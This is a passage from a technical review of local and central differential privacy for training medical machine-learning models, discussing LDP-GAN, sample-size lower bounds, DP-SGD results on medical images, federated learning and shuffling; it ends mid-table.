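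Choosing the network's size and when to stop training it is harder, because this usually means comparing versions on patients set aside for validation. If those patients' records are unperturbed, the choices depend on true data, and the finished network no longer satisfies the local guarantee. Qin and Bai avoided this for a competing classifier by fixing one of its settings in advance, because tuning it would have needed another private validation step. In their X-ray and retina benchmark, Singh and colleagues instead picked the best training pass by its test score.

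The recipient can validate the network on public patients or on perturbed records, though perturbed records are the wrong kind of input. The hospital can also run the tests itself, on patients whose records it has not released. If 1,000 such patients each report through randomised response at ε = 1 whether the network was right, the estimated accuracy has a standard deviation of up to 3.4 percentage points. If the hospital instead counts the correct answers and adds Laplace noise once to the total, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 points. The guarantee is then central rather than local, because it relies on trusting the hospital, but this is a sensible exception for an archive the hospital already holds. Testing 20 versions of the network on the same patients would multiply their ε by 20 under composition.

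### LDP-GAN

LDP-GAN, which generates artificial patients, is one of the few methods that train a neural network only on perturbed medical records. 권 (2022; spelled Gwon in English papers) tested it in *LDP-GAN*, a master's thesis at the University of Ulsan in South Korea. The data came from 6,625 heart patients at the Asan Medical Center, with 6,000 used for training and 625 held out. Each record had 493 variables: 51 yes/no, 60 counts and 382 continuous measurements. On average, 43.7% of a variable's values were missing.

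A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and the critic scores how real a record looks. LDP-GAN changes the usual procedure so that neither network uses a true record:

1. Perturb every patient's record once, with mechanisms such as randomised response for yes/no variables and Laplace noise for numbers.
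2. Have the generator produce artificial records without noise.
3. Add the same kind of noise to the artificial records.
4. Train the critic to tell the noisy real records from the noisy artificial ones, and train the generator to make them harder to tell apart.

After noise is added, the artificial records can match the noisy real ones only if they resembled the true records beforehand. Training therefore accounts for the known noise, as the corrected loss does, and the generator learns the pattern in the true records. Anyone can then train a diagnostic network on the artificial records without using more of the privacy budget.

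Gwon compared LDP-GAN with DP-GAN at ten values of ε from 0.1 to 20. DP-GAN trains on true records and adds noise to the gradients. One test used decision trees to predict each yes/no variable from the others. Up to ε = 1, the AUC was about 0.5 for both methods, so the artificial records were useless for prediction. LDP-GAN improved gradually from ε = 2.5, while DP-GAN improved abruptly at ε = 5. The next table shows how far, on average, the correlations between variables in the artificial records were from the true ones.

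| Stated ε | Average error in correlations, LDP-GAN | Average error in correlations, DP-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.330 |
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.485 |
| 2.5 | 0.102 | 0.239 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 0.081 |
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.065 |

The two columns are not directly comparable. The thesis does not describe dividing ε among the 493 variables, and its results would be impossible if ε had been divided. Splitting ε = 20 evenly would give each variable about 0.04, and the share of 6,000 patients with a given diagnosis could then be estimated only to within about 32 percentage points. If each variable had the stated ε, the total for a whole record would be 493 at a stated ε of 1 and 9,860 at 20, whereas the ε of a method that adds noise to gradients normally covers a whole record.

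Gwon also ran four membership inference tests. Three of them measured how close the generator could come to reproducing a patient's record:

- In the first, the attacker sees only artificial records and looks for one very close to the target. It almost never succeeded against either method up to ε = 2.5.
- In the second, the attacker can also choose the random numbers that go into the generator. LDP-GAN was more vulnerable than DP-GAN, and the success rate rose up to ε = 5 and then fell.
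- In the third, the attacker can also use the generator's gradients. The attack began to work at ε = 0.75 against LDP-GAN and at ε = 5 against DP-GAN.

The fourth test ranked 625 training patients and 625 held-out patients by the critic's score and counted how many of the top 200 came from the training set. The count would be about 100 if the scores revealed nothing about who was in the training set. LDP-GAN had higher counts than DP-GAN overall, which made this the third of the four tests in which it leaked more, even though it had never processed a true record.

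Only the fourth test properly measures whether an attacker can tell that a patient was in the training set. The other tests targeted only patients in the training set, so they do not show whether the generator can come equally close to patients it was not trained on, as a good generator might. None of the tests included an attack on the noisy records, which the recipient also holds. At ε = 1 per variable, an attacker who knows that a noisy record belongs to one of two patients with different values for 25 yes/no variables can pick the right patient more than 99% of the time.

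*LDP-GAN* (2023), the journal article on the method, concludes that it generates medical data with reasonable performance while protecting the training data from attacks. The thesis supports the claim about performance when ε is 5 or more, but at those settings the noise gives no meaningful formal protection to a whole record, and several of the attacks had some success. Gwon acknowledges that the trade-off between usefulness and privacy was not much better than DP-GAN's, and presents the smoother response to ε as the main advantage.

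### Predicting accuracy without running the experiment

Zheng and Hu calculate how often noise will change a classifier's answer. They study the opposite mismatch, in which a classifier trained on true records receives a noisy one, for example from a patient who does not trust the company running it. The calculation has two parts:

1. Find how far a patient's values can move before the classifier's answer changes. The computer queries the classifier at thousands of random points around the true values and widens the region until the answers start to differ. This works for any classifier, including a neural network.
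2. Calculate the probability that the mechanism's output falls inside that region, using the mechanism's formula.

In the simplest example, the patient's true value is 0.5 and the classifier gives the same answer for any value between 0.2 and 0.8. At ε = 2, the perturbed value stays in this region 45% of the time with Laplace noise, about 62% with randomised response over 100 levels, and about 85% with a version of the piecewise mechanism whose output stays between 0 and 1. For classifiers whose answer stays the same when the value changes by up to a tenth of the range, the piecewise mechanism was generally best at ε of 2 or more.

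One experiment used a stroke dataset with six inputs and added noise only to age and body mass index (BMI). For one 79-year-old patient, a logistic regression classifier's prediction did not change as long as the released age stayed in the top 37% of the range, whatever the BMI. The piecewise mechanism releases an age in that part of the range 59% of the time at ε = 1 for each noisy variable, 77% at ε = 2 and 91% at ε = 4. The combined ε for the two variables is twice the value for each, and the other four inputs, including high blood pressure, have no protection.

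These predictions closely matched the results of 2,000 random draws for logistic regression. They were too pessimistic for random forests, which have more irregular boundaries between answers, and much too pessimistic for the one neural network, which classified handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. All 49 pixels have to stay inside the region at once, so even if each did so 90% of the time, the guaranteed probability would be only 0.6%. For the piecewise mechanism, the guaranteed probability began to rise noticeably only above ε = 4 per pixel, or 196 for the whole image.

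The digit test also used a looser definition of privacy, under which the mechanism releases the original image unchanged with probability 0.1. With hospital records, this would expose about one patient in ten. Because the network was trained on clean images, the method does not predict how accurate a network trained on perturbed records would be. The paper treats that as a separate problem.

### Checking how a dataset was prepared

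Some uses of perturbed training data require much less information than diagnosis does. For example, Li and colleagues share perturbed data so that an outside checker can tell whether a researcher skipped a step when preparing the data for a model. Their diabetes dataset has 253,680 survey responses with 21 variables, and 13.9% of respondents have diabetes.

The researcher may have skipped any of four optional steps: removing duplicates, removing outliers, putting variables on a common scale, and resampling so that rare outcomes appear more often. The checker trains 15 reference models on the noisy data, one with every step and 14 with one or more missing. It then sends 500 test records to the researcher's model and each reference model, and compares the models' accuracy, the spread of their predictions and the weight they give to each variable. The models are logistic regressions, decision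 trees and random forests, not neural networks.

On the diabetes data, the checker correctly identified the missing steps 70% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 85% of the time without noise, compared with 7% for guessing. All the reference models learn from the same noisy data, so the noise affects them in similar ways and the differences between them remain. For example, skipping the resampling step changes how often a model predicts diabetes, and this change is clear over 500 records.

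The evidence is less consistent than these figures suggest. Elsewhere, the paper reports an F1 score of only 0.26 for the same task at ε = 1, and an accuracy of at most 53% without noise in a test of different step orders. The checker's accuracy was usually above 90% on the simpler question of whether anything was missing. But 14 of the 15 versions have something missing, so if the tests covered them equally, always answering "yes" would be 93% accurate.

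The privacy budget is small for perturbed medical data. If the paper scales the noise to each variable's range, the record-level ε for 21 variables is 2.1 at the lowest setting. An attack that tried to tell whether a person was in the diabetes data did no better than guessing up to a stated ε of 100, but at an ε of 100 the noise scale is only 1% of each variable's range.

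## Why perturbing each record takes so many more patients

The medical tables that researchers have perturbed so far had a few thousand patients each, and they became useful only at values of ε that protect almost nobody. More patients would help, but with local noise, even answering one yes/no question takes surprisingly many.

### One count under central and local noise

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its n patients have diabetes. Under central differential privacy, it counts them and adds one random number to the total. Changing one patient's record changes the count by at most 1, so Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε is enough for ε-differential privacy. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 patients at ε = 1, however many patients the hospital has.

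Local differential privacy adds a separate random error to every answer. Many of these errors cancel out, but the total error grows with the square root of the number of patients, n. With randomised response, the estimated number of cases has a standard deviation of √n · e^(ε/2)/(e^ε − 1), or 0.96√n at ε = 1.

Dividing a count by n gives the share of patients. The error in that share shrinks in proportion to 1/n under central noise and 1/√n under local noise, so halving it takes twice as many patients with central noise and four times as many with local noise. The table gives standard deviations at ε = 1, with those for shares in percentage points.

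| Patients | Count, central | Count, local | Share, central | Share, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 30 | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 68 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 | 303 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 960 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

A local release would need about 11.5 million patients to match the precision of a central count over 5,000.

### A disease with 25 cases

Perturbing each record obscures rare diseases most. Suppose 25 of the 5,000 patients have one, and the hospital randomises each patient's yes/no label at ε = 1. On average, the release marks 1,356 patients "yes", and only 18 of them have the disease. The recipient's estimate of the number of cases averages 25, with a standard deviation of 68. About 36% of releases would give a negative estimate, and a hospital with no cases would produce much the same data. A network trained on these labels has to learn the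 disease from 18 true positives mixed with 1,338 false positives.

The standard deviation falls to 30 cases at ε = 2 and 5.8 at ε = 5, but only if the hospital releases nothing else about the patient. If it splits a record-level ε of 1 equally over 23 variables, the standard deviation is about 1,600 cases.

Even true records give only an estimate of how common the disease is in the wider population. With 5,000 patients, the sampling error is about 5 cases, or a fifth of the case count. Randomised answers at ε = 1 would need about 925,000 patients to reach the same precision. The gap widens for rarer diseases. If the disease were half as common, the same relative precision would need twice as many true records but about four times as many randomised ones.

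A better mechanism would not remove the need for more patients. Duchi and colleagues proved a limit on how well anyone can tell two populations apart from perturbed records, whichever mechanism produced them. For small ε, the evidence in each perturbed record is at most proportional to ε² times the square of the difference between the populations. If the populations differ only in a disease that affects one person in 200 in one and nobody in the other, that square is 1/40,000.

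### The cost of each extra variable

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013) showed in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* that, for many problems involving records with d variables, local differential privacy reduces the effective number of patients from n to about nε²/d.

Their 2016 paper states the result precisely for averages. Each record is a list of d numbers with Euclidean length at most r, and the hospital perturbs each record independently, with ε at most 1. Once n is large, the best mechanism and estimation method have a squared error of the order of dr²/(nε²) on the worst-case population. Without privacy, the squared error is at most r²/n. Ignoring constant factors, n perturbed records therefore estimate the average roughly as accurately as nε²/d unperturbed ones.

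The next table applies the formula to datasets from earlier sections at a record-level ε of 1.

| Dataset | Records | Values per record | Roughly equivalent number of true records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes table (Qin and Bai) | 2,214 | 9 | 246 |
| Intensive-care table (Sung and colleagues) | 3,792 | 23 | 165 |
| Heart patients (Gwon) | 6,000 | 493 | 12 |
| Chest X-rays (Singh and colleagues) | 5,800 | 65,536 | 0.09 |

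The last row exaggerates the problem, because a network does not need the average of every pixel to recognise pneumonia. If a network trained on public images first reduced each X-ray to 16 values, the formula would give about 360.

As with averages in patient tables, a mechanism that splits the budget over all d variables does worse than the formula, because its squared error grows with d² instead of d. Duchi and colleagues tested this on records they simulated from published totals of 959,715 drug-related emergency visits, with one yes/no variable for each of 27 drugs. At a record-level ε of 0.5, their mechanism based on rows of plus and minus signs had about a fifth of the error of Laplace noise. (The paper's introduction instead gives a factor of five for the squared error, which would be a smaller gain.) Even so, the lower limit they plot for the largest error over the 27 drugs is about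 2 percentage points with 600,000 visits. With an error that large, a recipient could not reliably tell a drug involved in 1% of visits from one involved in none.

The same penalty of d applies to logistic regression, which predicts a yes/no outcome from a weighted sum of variables. For this model, the proof also covers methods that choose each new question after seeing earlier answers. Duchi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 142,500 Chinese blog posts to predict which ones the authorities had censored. One version used the 458 words that appeared in at least 0.5% of the posts, and the other used the 24 that appeared in at least 10%. The table shows their best mechanism's error rates on posts held out from training.

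| ε | Error with 458 words | Error with 24 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 40.6% |
| 4 | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| No privacy | 25.6% | 35.0% |

A model that always answered "not censored" would be wrong 47% of the time. The 434 extra words removed more than a quarter of the errors without privacy, but made the model slightly worse with local noise, because each word added noise as well as information. A hospital may therefore get a better network by releasing ten well-chosen variables than by releasing a hundred.

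A hospital has to choose which variables to release without looking at its patients' data, and finding the important ones from a perturbed release is hard. If only one variable has a nonzero average, a statistician with the true records can estimate all the averages accurately even when there are exponentially more variables than patients. Under local differential privacy with ε around 1, accurate estimation becomes impossible once there are as many variables as patients. A few thousand perturbed genomes are therefore too few to find one important variant among millions.

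Estimating the full distribution of a measurement is harder than estimating its average. For a moderately smooth distribution, Duchi and colleagues show that the squared error shrinks as n^(−2/3) with true records and n^(−1/2) with the best local mechanism. If the hospital adds Laplace noise to the measurement, the error can shrink no faster than n^(−2/7). Ignoring constants, matching the accuracy of 5,000 true records at ε = 1 would take about 85,000 patients with the best mechanism and 430 million with Laplace noise. Simple additive noise is therefore a poor choice if the recipient needs to know, for example, how many patients have potassium levels at each end of the range.

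### What changes at larger ε

The formula nε²/d no longer applies above ε = 1. The lower bound on the error contains (e^ε − 1)² in place of ε², and at ε = 5 this is about 21,700 instead of 25. But the error that the paper guarantees for its own mechanism hardly improves beyond ε = 1, so there is a wide gap between that guarantee and the lower bound.

By composition, a hospital can run a mechanism with ε = 1 five times on the same record, with fresh noise each time, and release all five results at a total ε of 5. Averaging them divides the noise variance by five, so the effective number of patients grows at least in proportion to ε. For the 6,000 heart patients with 493 variables, increasing the record-level ε from 1 to 10 would raise the effective number from about 12 to at least about 120.

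For a single yes/no variable, raising ε from 1 to 5 divides the noise variance of randomised response by 135. The improvement is much smaller for a wide record because all its variables must share the larger privacy budget.

### Records that answer only once

The limits so far would apply even if the recipient could keep querying the hospital, and a one-off release adds others. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, needs the average gradient at the current weights, which depend on the gradients from all earlier steps. Interactive methods, like the one Wang and colleagues tested on census records, collect noisy gradients from new people at every step. The recipient of a one-off release can only compute gradients from records that are already noisy.

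This matters little for linear regression, where the recipient can correct the fitted slopes, but much more for logistic regression and neural networks. Duchi and colleagues write that there is generally no efficient standard method for fitting models like logistic regression when each person's variables and outcome are perturbed in advance, and recommend interactive gradient descent instead.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed that, leaving aside modest differences in the number of patients, local methods can learn exactly what a learner could find out by asking only for approximate population averages, such as the share of smokers over 60 who have had a heart attack. Most learning methods that tolerate noise work this way. One exception is learning a parity rule, in which the label depends on whether a patient has an odd or even number of conditions from a hidden list. Checking only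 some of the listed conditions reveals nothing about the label. Under central differential privacy, a trusted party with the true data can learn the rule from a moderate number of records, but a local method needs a number that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Diseases rarely follow such a rule, so this limit matters more in theory than it does for hospitals.

"What Can We Learn Privately?" (Kasiviswanathan et al.) also constructs a problem, masked parity, in which the answers to one round of questions determine what to ask in the next. The problem is easy to solve in two rounds, but a single round needs exponentially many records. This left open whether ordinary medical prediction is also that hard in a single round.

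Smith, Thakurta and Upadhyay (2017), in *Is Interaction Necessary for Distributed Private Learning?*, studied a more realistic family of problems that includes logistic regression. If each patient takes part in one round, getting within α of the lowest possible error takes on the order of p/(ε²α²) patients, where p is the number of weights. Their method with a single round for all patients needs at least on the order of 1/(ε²α^(p+1)), times a factor that grows exponentially with p. For 23 weights, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the first formula gives about 2,300 patients and the second more than 10²⁴.

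They proved that some exponential growth is unavoidable for single-round methods that, like gradient descent, learn about the loss only near chosen settings of the weights. Other single-round methods may avoid this growth. For linear regression, one round is enough to reach the best possible error. Allowing a limited number of rounds also helps a great deal. One of their methods needs on the order of p·ln(ε²n/p) rounds, which is about 200 for 23 weights and 100,000 patients at ε = 1.

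Later proofs were not limited to particular methods. Daniely and Feldman (2018), in *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation*, considered rules that add up weighted yes/no variables and answer "yes" above a threshold, like many clinical risk scores. Interactive local methods can learn these rules from a reasonable number of records. A single-round method that works for every possible population needs on the order of 2^(cd)/e^ε records, for some constant c, just to do better than guessing. One round works with far fewer records if the recipient already knows how the input variables are distributed and a wide margin separates the patients who score "yes" from those who score "no". *Interaction is necessary for distributed learning with privacy or communication constraints* (2019) proved that a wide margin alone does not help, and that the number of records needed also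 grows exponentially for ordinary losses like the one used in logistic regression.

These limits also apply to neural networks. Training on released records is post-processing of a single round of answers, so using a larger network or a better training method does not remove them. However, the limits are for the worst case. For any one-off release of moderate size, some population exists on which every network trained on that release will fail, but a particular hospital's patients may be much easier to learn from. The recipient can also use public records to estimate how the inputs are distributed, a situation that Daniely and Feldman found easier.

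Because of the division by e^ε, the limit disappears at a record-level ε in the thousands, as in several of the published medical studies, but the release then offers practically no privacy. At ε = 1 with hundreds of variables, a hospital has no general assurance that its release will be good enough to train a useful network. It can check easily by perturbing a similar public dataset in the same way and training on that.

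A hospital that can keep a connection open can instead train on patients as they arrive. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) analyse this approach in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Online Local Private Learning with SGD*, giving hospital admissions as an example. Each new patient contributes one noisy gradient, and the server updates the weights before moving on to the next patient. Because each patient contributes only once, training for longer does not raise anyone's ε.

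Their analysis covers convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. They also found that clipping gradients, the standard way to limit sensitivity, biased the weights of a logistic regression, so they reduced the influence of extreme records instead. The protocol does not release a dataset, so the recipient cannot later train a different network on the same patients without using more of the patients' privacy budget.

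### Systems already in use

The best-known local systems collect much simpler data from many more people. According to Smith and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people run Google's RAPPOR. Apple uses local noise to count popular emoji, websites that drain a laptop's battery, and the types of health data that people use most. *Analysis, Design, and Implementation of a User-Friendly Differential Privacy Application* (Tjhin, Akbar and colleagues, 2025) gives an ε of 2 for the health count.

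A count like this suits local noise well because each device contributes one category and the company needs only the overall shares. If ten million devices each reported one category at ε = 2 through optimised unary encoding, the estimated share of a rare category would have a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. With 5,000 patients, it would be 1.2 points. Apple counts which types of health data people use, such as sleep or heart rate, whereas a clinical network has to learn from the readings themselves.

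Tjhin and colleagues also summarise the ε values used in a list of deployed systems. Where δ is zero, ε ranges from 0.1 to 16, averages about 4.4, and is most often 2. Where δ is above zero, ε ranges from 0.3 to 49 and averages 13. They suggest an ε of 2 as a reasonable starting point. But the list includes central systems such as the US census, which add far less noise than local ones at the same ε. A hospital that used an ε of 2 to release whole records locally would get much less accurate data than most of these systems do.

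### Small groups of patients

A network can perform well on average but badly for a minority of patients, and local noise makes this more likely when the hospital perturbs every variable. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients belong to an ethnic minority, and the hospital randomises their diabetes status at ε = 1 but releases their ethnicity unchanged. The estimated share with diabetes then has a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points in the minority and 1.0 in the majority.

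The result is far worse if the hospital also randomises ethnicity, with its own ε of 1. Only 5% of the patients whom the release lists as minority actually belong to the minority, so any pattern a network finds among them comes almost entirely from the majority. The recipient can correct for the known noise, but if 20 of the 200 minority patients have diabetes, the corrected estimate of that number has a standard deviation of 98. If diabetes shows up differently in this group, a network cannot learn that from the release.

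Research on fairness has nevertheless reached mixed results. Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi, in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness* (2023), perturbed several sensitive attributes, such as race and sex, and trained classifiers on three benchmark datasets. Fairness improved slightly, with little loss of performance. Makhlouf and colleagues then examined the conflicting findings in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (2024) and showed that noise on one sensitive attribute can either narrow or widen the gaps between groups, depending on how the attribute, the other variables and the outcome are related. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) designs the noise on the sensitive attribute to reduce unfairness.

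The improvements make sense in that setting. If a lender's past decisions favoured men, randomising sex makes it harder for a classifier to copy the bias, while income and employment history stay accurate. The fairness measures mostly compare how often each group receives a favourable decision. In medicine, sex and ethnicity can be useful for diagnosis, and a hospital cares more about how many sick patients the network misses in each group. A release that protects whole records also adds noise to every variable, so the network loses accurate information about small groups that the classifiers in these experiments could still use.

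## Other ways to protect patients in the training data

A hospital holds the true records, so it could train the network itself with DP-SGD and release only the weights. At the same ε, that network would be far more accurate than one trained on perturbed records.

Patients who distrust whoever collects their data have good reason to add noise themselves, but that reason doesn't apply to an archive the hospital can already read. This is the main argument against local noise for hospitals, and it is a strong one.

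There are better reasons to release perturbed records. Some tasks need individual rows, such as checking how a researcher prepared a dataset or adding a diagnosis to scans that a biobank already holds. Outside developers also want to design their own networks and try many versions. Ten networks trained with DP-SGD at ε = 1 each would use a total ε of 10, but developers can train any number of networks on one perturbed release without increasing its ε.

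Developers can also use records where they are held instead of receiving a copy. *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data* (Mizani, Sheikh and Banerjee, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In the first, researchers never see the records and the data holder runs every query for them, so each summary, outlier check and trial model uses some of the privacy budget. In the second, approved researchers work on de-identified records inside a secure data environment and add noise only to the results they publish. This uses much less of the budget, but the ε covers only the published results, not what the researchers see or the choices they make from the true data, such as which variables to keep.

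### DP-SGD on medical data

In their review, Mohammadi and colleagues found that medical networks usually stay useful at an ε of about 10 but often lose much of their accuracy at about 1. The table gives some of the results they collected. The first two rows come from *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024).

| Data and measure | No privacy | Larger ε | Smaller ε |
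|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 89.7% | 87.4% (ε = 7.9) | 84.0% (ε = 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT scans, AUC | 99.7% | 99.3% (ε = 8) | 92.0% (ε = 0.5) |
| Speech disorders, accuracy | 99.1% | 95% (ε = 7.5) | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) |
| Skin photographs, accuracy | 69.1% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |

Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the larger losses in speech and skin photographs mainly to smaller datasets and more varied inputs. The loss also depends on the task. In *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*, Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021) trained one network to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays and another to outline the liver on CT scans. The AUC for pneumonia fell from 96.0% to 88.2% at ε = 2.69 and to 84.8% at ε = 0.52. The liver network's Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.950 to 0.943. The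 ε for that training run was 0.12 under one accounting method and 0.35 under another.

The network's starting weights also make a large difference. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets to train networks that recognise five findings. Each network started from random weights, weights pretrained on everyday photographs, or weights pretrained on a separate collection of chest X-rays. The table shows AUC in percent. The smallest dataset had 12,000 X-rays for training.

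| Starting weights | Average of five datasets, no privacy | Average of five datasets, ε ≤ 1 | Smallest dataset, no privacy | Smallest dataset, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9 | 52.1 | 51.5 | 52.2 |
| Photographs with labels | 84.6 | 66.8 | 88.5 | 59.4 |
| Photographs without labels | 85.7 | 73.2 | 90.2 | 77.9 |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary training | 87.1 | 82.1 | 94.3 | 90.5 |
| Chest X-rays, DP-SGD | 84.4 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |

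The best starting weights came from a network that had already learned the same five findings from 153,255 X-rays of other patients. Much of the accuracy at ε ≤ 1 therefore comes from people whom that ε does not cover. In the last row, pretraining used DP-SGD at ε = 7.93, which gives those people some protection too but lowers AUC by about five points.

Training fewer weights also helps, because DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves most of the network fixed, raised the AUC on the smallest dataset from 90.5% to 92.5% at ε ≤ 1. Patients aged 70 or over usually had the lowest AUC of any age or sex group.

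The study also reports that good starting weights use less of the privacy budget, because the best version of the network appeared early in training, at an ε of 0.2 on the smallest dataset. The privacy proof does not support this claim. The researchers continued training to the end of the budget and chose the best version by comparing all of them, so their choice also depended on the later versions, and the ε to quote is the full budget.

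### Why these ε values differ from a per-pixel ε

Singh and colleagues added local noise to chest X-rays and lost little accuracy even at their noisiest setting. That setting had an ε of 0.25 per pixel, which adds up to 16,384 for the whole image. The chest X-ray network above, trained with DP-SGD, lost 5.7 points of AUC, but its ε of 0.5 covered the whole image, so the two results don't show that local noise works better. A local release with a whole-image ε of 7.9 would need Laplace noise with a scale of about 8,300 on pixels that range from 0 to 1.

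The local ε and the DP-SGD ε are not equivalent, even after both are converted to whole images. The local ε limits how well someone holding the noisy X-ray can tell which image it came from. The DP-SGD ε limits how well someone holding the finished network can tell whether an X-ray was in the training data. With DP-SGD, nobody outside the hospital receives the X-ray, even with noise added. The DP-SGD guarantee also includes a δ and usually covers one image rather than one patient.

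### Central noise on UK Biobank records

Mizani and colleagues tested central noise in an analysis of risk factors for an asthma attack within a year. They used the records of 22,165 people with asthma in UK Biobank, a British research database. They fitted a logistic regression to the true records, and the software added noise during the fitting. They did not perturb the records themselves, so the results do not show how well a local release would work.

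The study measured each risk factor by its odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means people with the factor have twice the odds of an attack, and a ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. The table shows some of the changes for one fixed sequence of random numbers.

| Risk factor | No noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 1.27 | 1.15 at ε = 0.69, 0.63 at ε = 0.1 |
| Chest pain, breathlessness or wheezing | 2.84 | 2.35 at ε = 0.69 |
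| Female sex | 1.35 | 0.95 at ε = 0.25 |

At ε = 0.1, obesity appeared to protect people from attacks. The reported 95% confidence interval, 0.57 to 0.70, was far from the original estimate, so it evidently did not allow for the privacy noise, and a reader would have had no warning that the result was wrong.

Results below ε = ln 2, about 0.69, changed noticeably with the random numbers used. Estimates for rare conditions became unstable at much higher ε. Only 168 people had chronic kidney disease, and its odds ratio rose from 1.81 at ε = 5 to 5.32 at ε = 1.1 in a smaller analysis that matched each person who had an attack with a similar person who did not. Mizani and colleagues warn that researchers could rerun the noise until they get a result they like. They recommend fixing the random numbers in the study plan or averaging over several runs. Each extra run on the true records uses more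 of the privacy budget.

A local release would have done much worse. At ε = 0.69, 22,165 perturbed records with 13 risk factors and the outcome would be about as informative as 760 true ones, by the nε²/d formula. About six of those 760 people would have chronic kidney disease.

### Private images with public labels

Rao and colleagues report much higher accuracy than DP-SGD with a method that protects the training images but treats their labels as public. The last layer of a classifier, called softmax, turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. At each training step, the method does the following:

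1. Calculate the probabilities for each image in a random group.
2. Replace them with random probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of numbers that add up to 1. The true probabilities determine the average.
3. Calculate the loss from the random probabilities and the true label.
4. Work out the gradients and update the weights, without clipping.

On DermaMNIST, a set of small photographs of skin lesions, the method was 76.3% accurate at ε = 7.42, compared with 72.6% for DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images, it was 83.0% accurate at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD.

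The privacy proof covers the random probabilities but not the gradients. Rao and colleagues argue that step 4 uses only the random probabilities and is therefore post-processing. But to find a gradient, the computer also has to work out how the probabilities respond to each weight, and this depends on the true image. In the simplest classifier, the scores are z = Wx, where x is the list of pixel values and W is a table of weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for one patient is

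∂L/∂W = u xᵀ,

where L is the loss and u is its gradient with respect to the scores. The noise affects only u, so every row of the gradient is a multiple of the true image. Anyone who saw an update from a single patient could read off the image, apart from an overall scale factor. In a deeper network, the gradient of each fully connected layer contains that layer's true inputs in the same way.

If step 4 used only the random probabilities, they would not depend on the weights, so the gradient would be zero and the network would learn nothing. But the paper's analysis shows that the average gradient with respect to the scores points in the same direction as in ordinary training.

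Mixing many patients in each group makes an image harder to extract, and the finished network probably reveals less than a single update would. But the proof does not cover either effect, and without clipping, nothing limits how far one patient can move the weights. The networks also use batch normalisation, which normally means the finished network stores averages calculated from the true training images. The reported accuracies are therefore not evidence of how much accuracy is lost by guaranteeing ε = 1 or ε = 7.42.

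A corrected version would still leave the diagnosis unprotected. Rao and colleagues suggest that public health registries may already make diagnoses available, but a registry that publishes totals does not reveal which patient has a disease.

### Noise on federated model updates

In *Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation*, Khan, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026) simulated federated learning with brain scans of 1,251 patients from 33 institutions. The network learned to outline brain tumours over 20 rounds, with six institutions in each. A central server clipped their updates, gave more weight to those close to the average, combined them and added Gaussian noise.

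The average Dice score over three tumour labels was 0.71 without noise, 0.72 at ε = 10 per round and 0.56 at ε = 1 per round. Khan and colleagues give total ε values of 200 and 20 for the 20 rounds. These totals apply to the protection of one institution's contribution, a larger unit than one patient's record, but they cover only one block of the network's weights. The network has 95 layers, and the privacy losses from all its blocks add up.

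Khan and colleagues also scaled the noise to an estimate of the sensitivity, which they made by swapping one institution's update for an artificial one and measuring the change. They acknowledge that this does not give a formal bound. The bound they can prove is four times the clipping limit of 100. At ε = 1 per round, that would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1,900 on every weight, and no network could outline a tumour with weights that noisy. The experiment shows how one amount of noise affects accuracy, but not how accurate the network would be with a proven ε of 20.

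The server in this arrangement sees each institution's update before adding noise. Hospitals that do not trust it can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the combined update, or add noise themselves before sending their updates. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI*, a master's dissertation by Hoang (2025), tested the second option on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. Adjusting the noise during training gave an accuracy of up to 80.4% with two hospitals, five to seven points better than fixed noise. But ε ranged from 100 to 2,000, so there was practically no formal privacy guarantee.

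### Shuffling

Shuffling adds an intermediary between the patients and the recipient. Each patient's device perturbs its report, and the intermediary removes the names and passes the reports on in random order. The recipient cannot tell who sent which report, so each report needs less noise for the same level of privacy.

The mechanisms that Mohammadi and colleagues list for medical studies do not include shuffling, so this example is a calculation. Suppose 10,000 patients answer a yes/no question, and their answers are shuffled so that the recipient learns only how many said "yes". If each device flips its answer with a probability of 0.35%, the local ε is 5.65. But together the flips make the total uncertain enough to satisfy a central ε of 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶, even if the recipient knows the true answers of all the patients but one. The table compares three ways to reach ε = 1 against the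 recipient.

| Method | Answers flipped | Standard deviation of the estimated number of "yes" patients |
|---|---|---|
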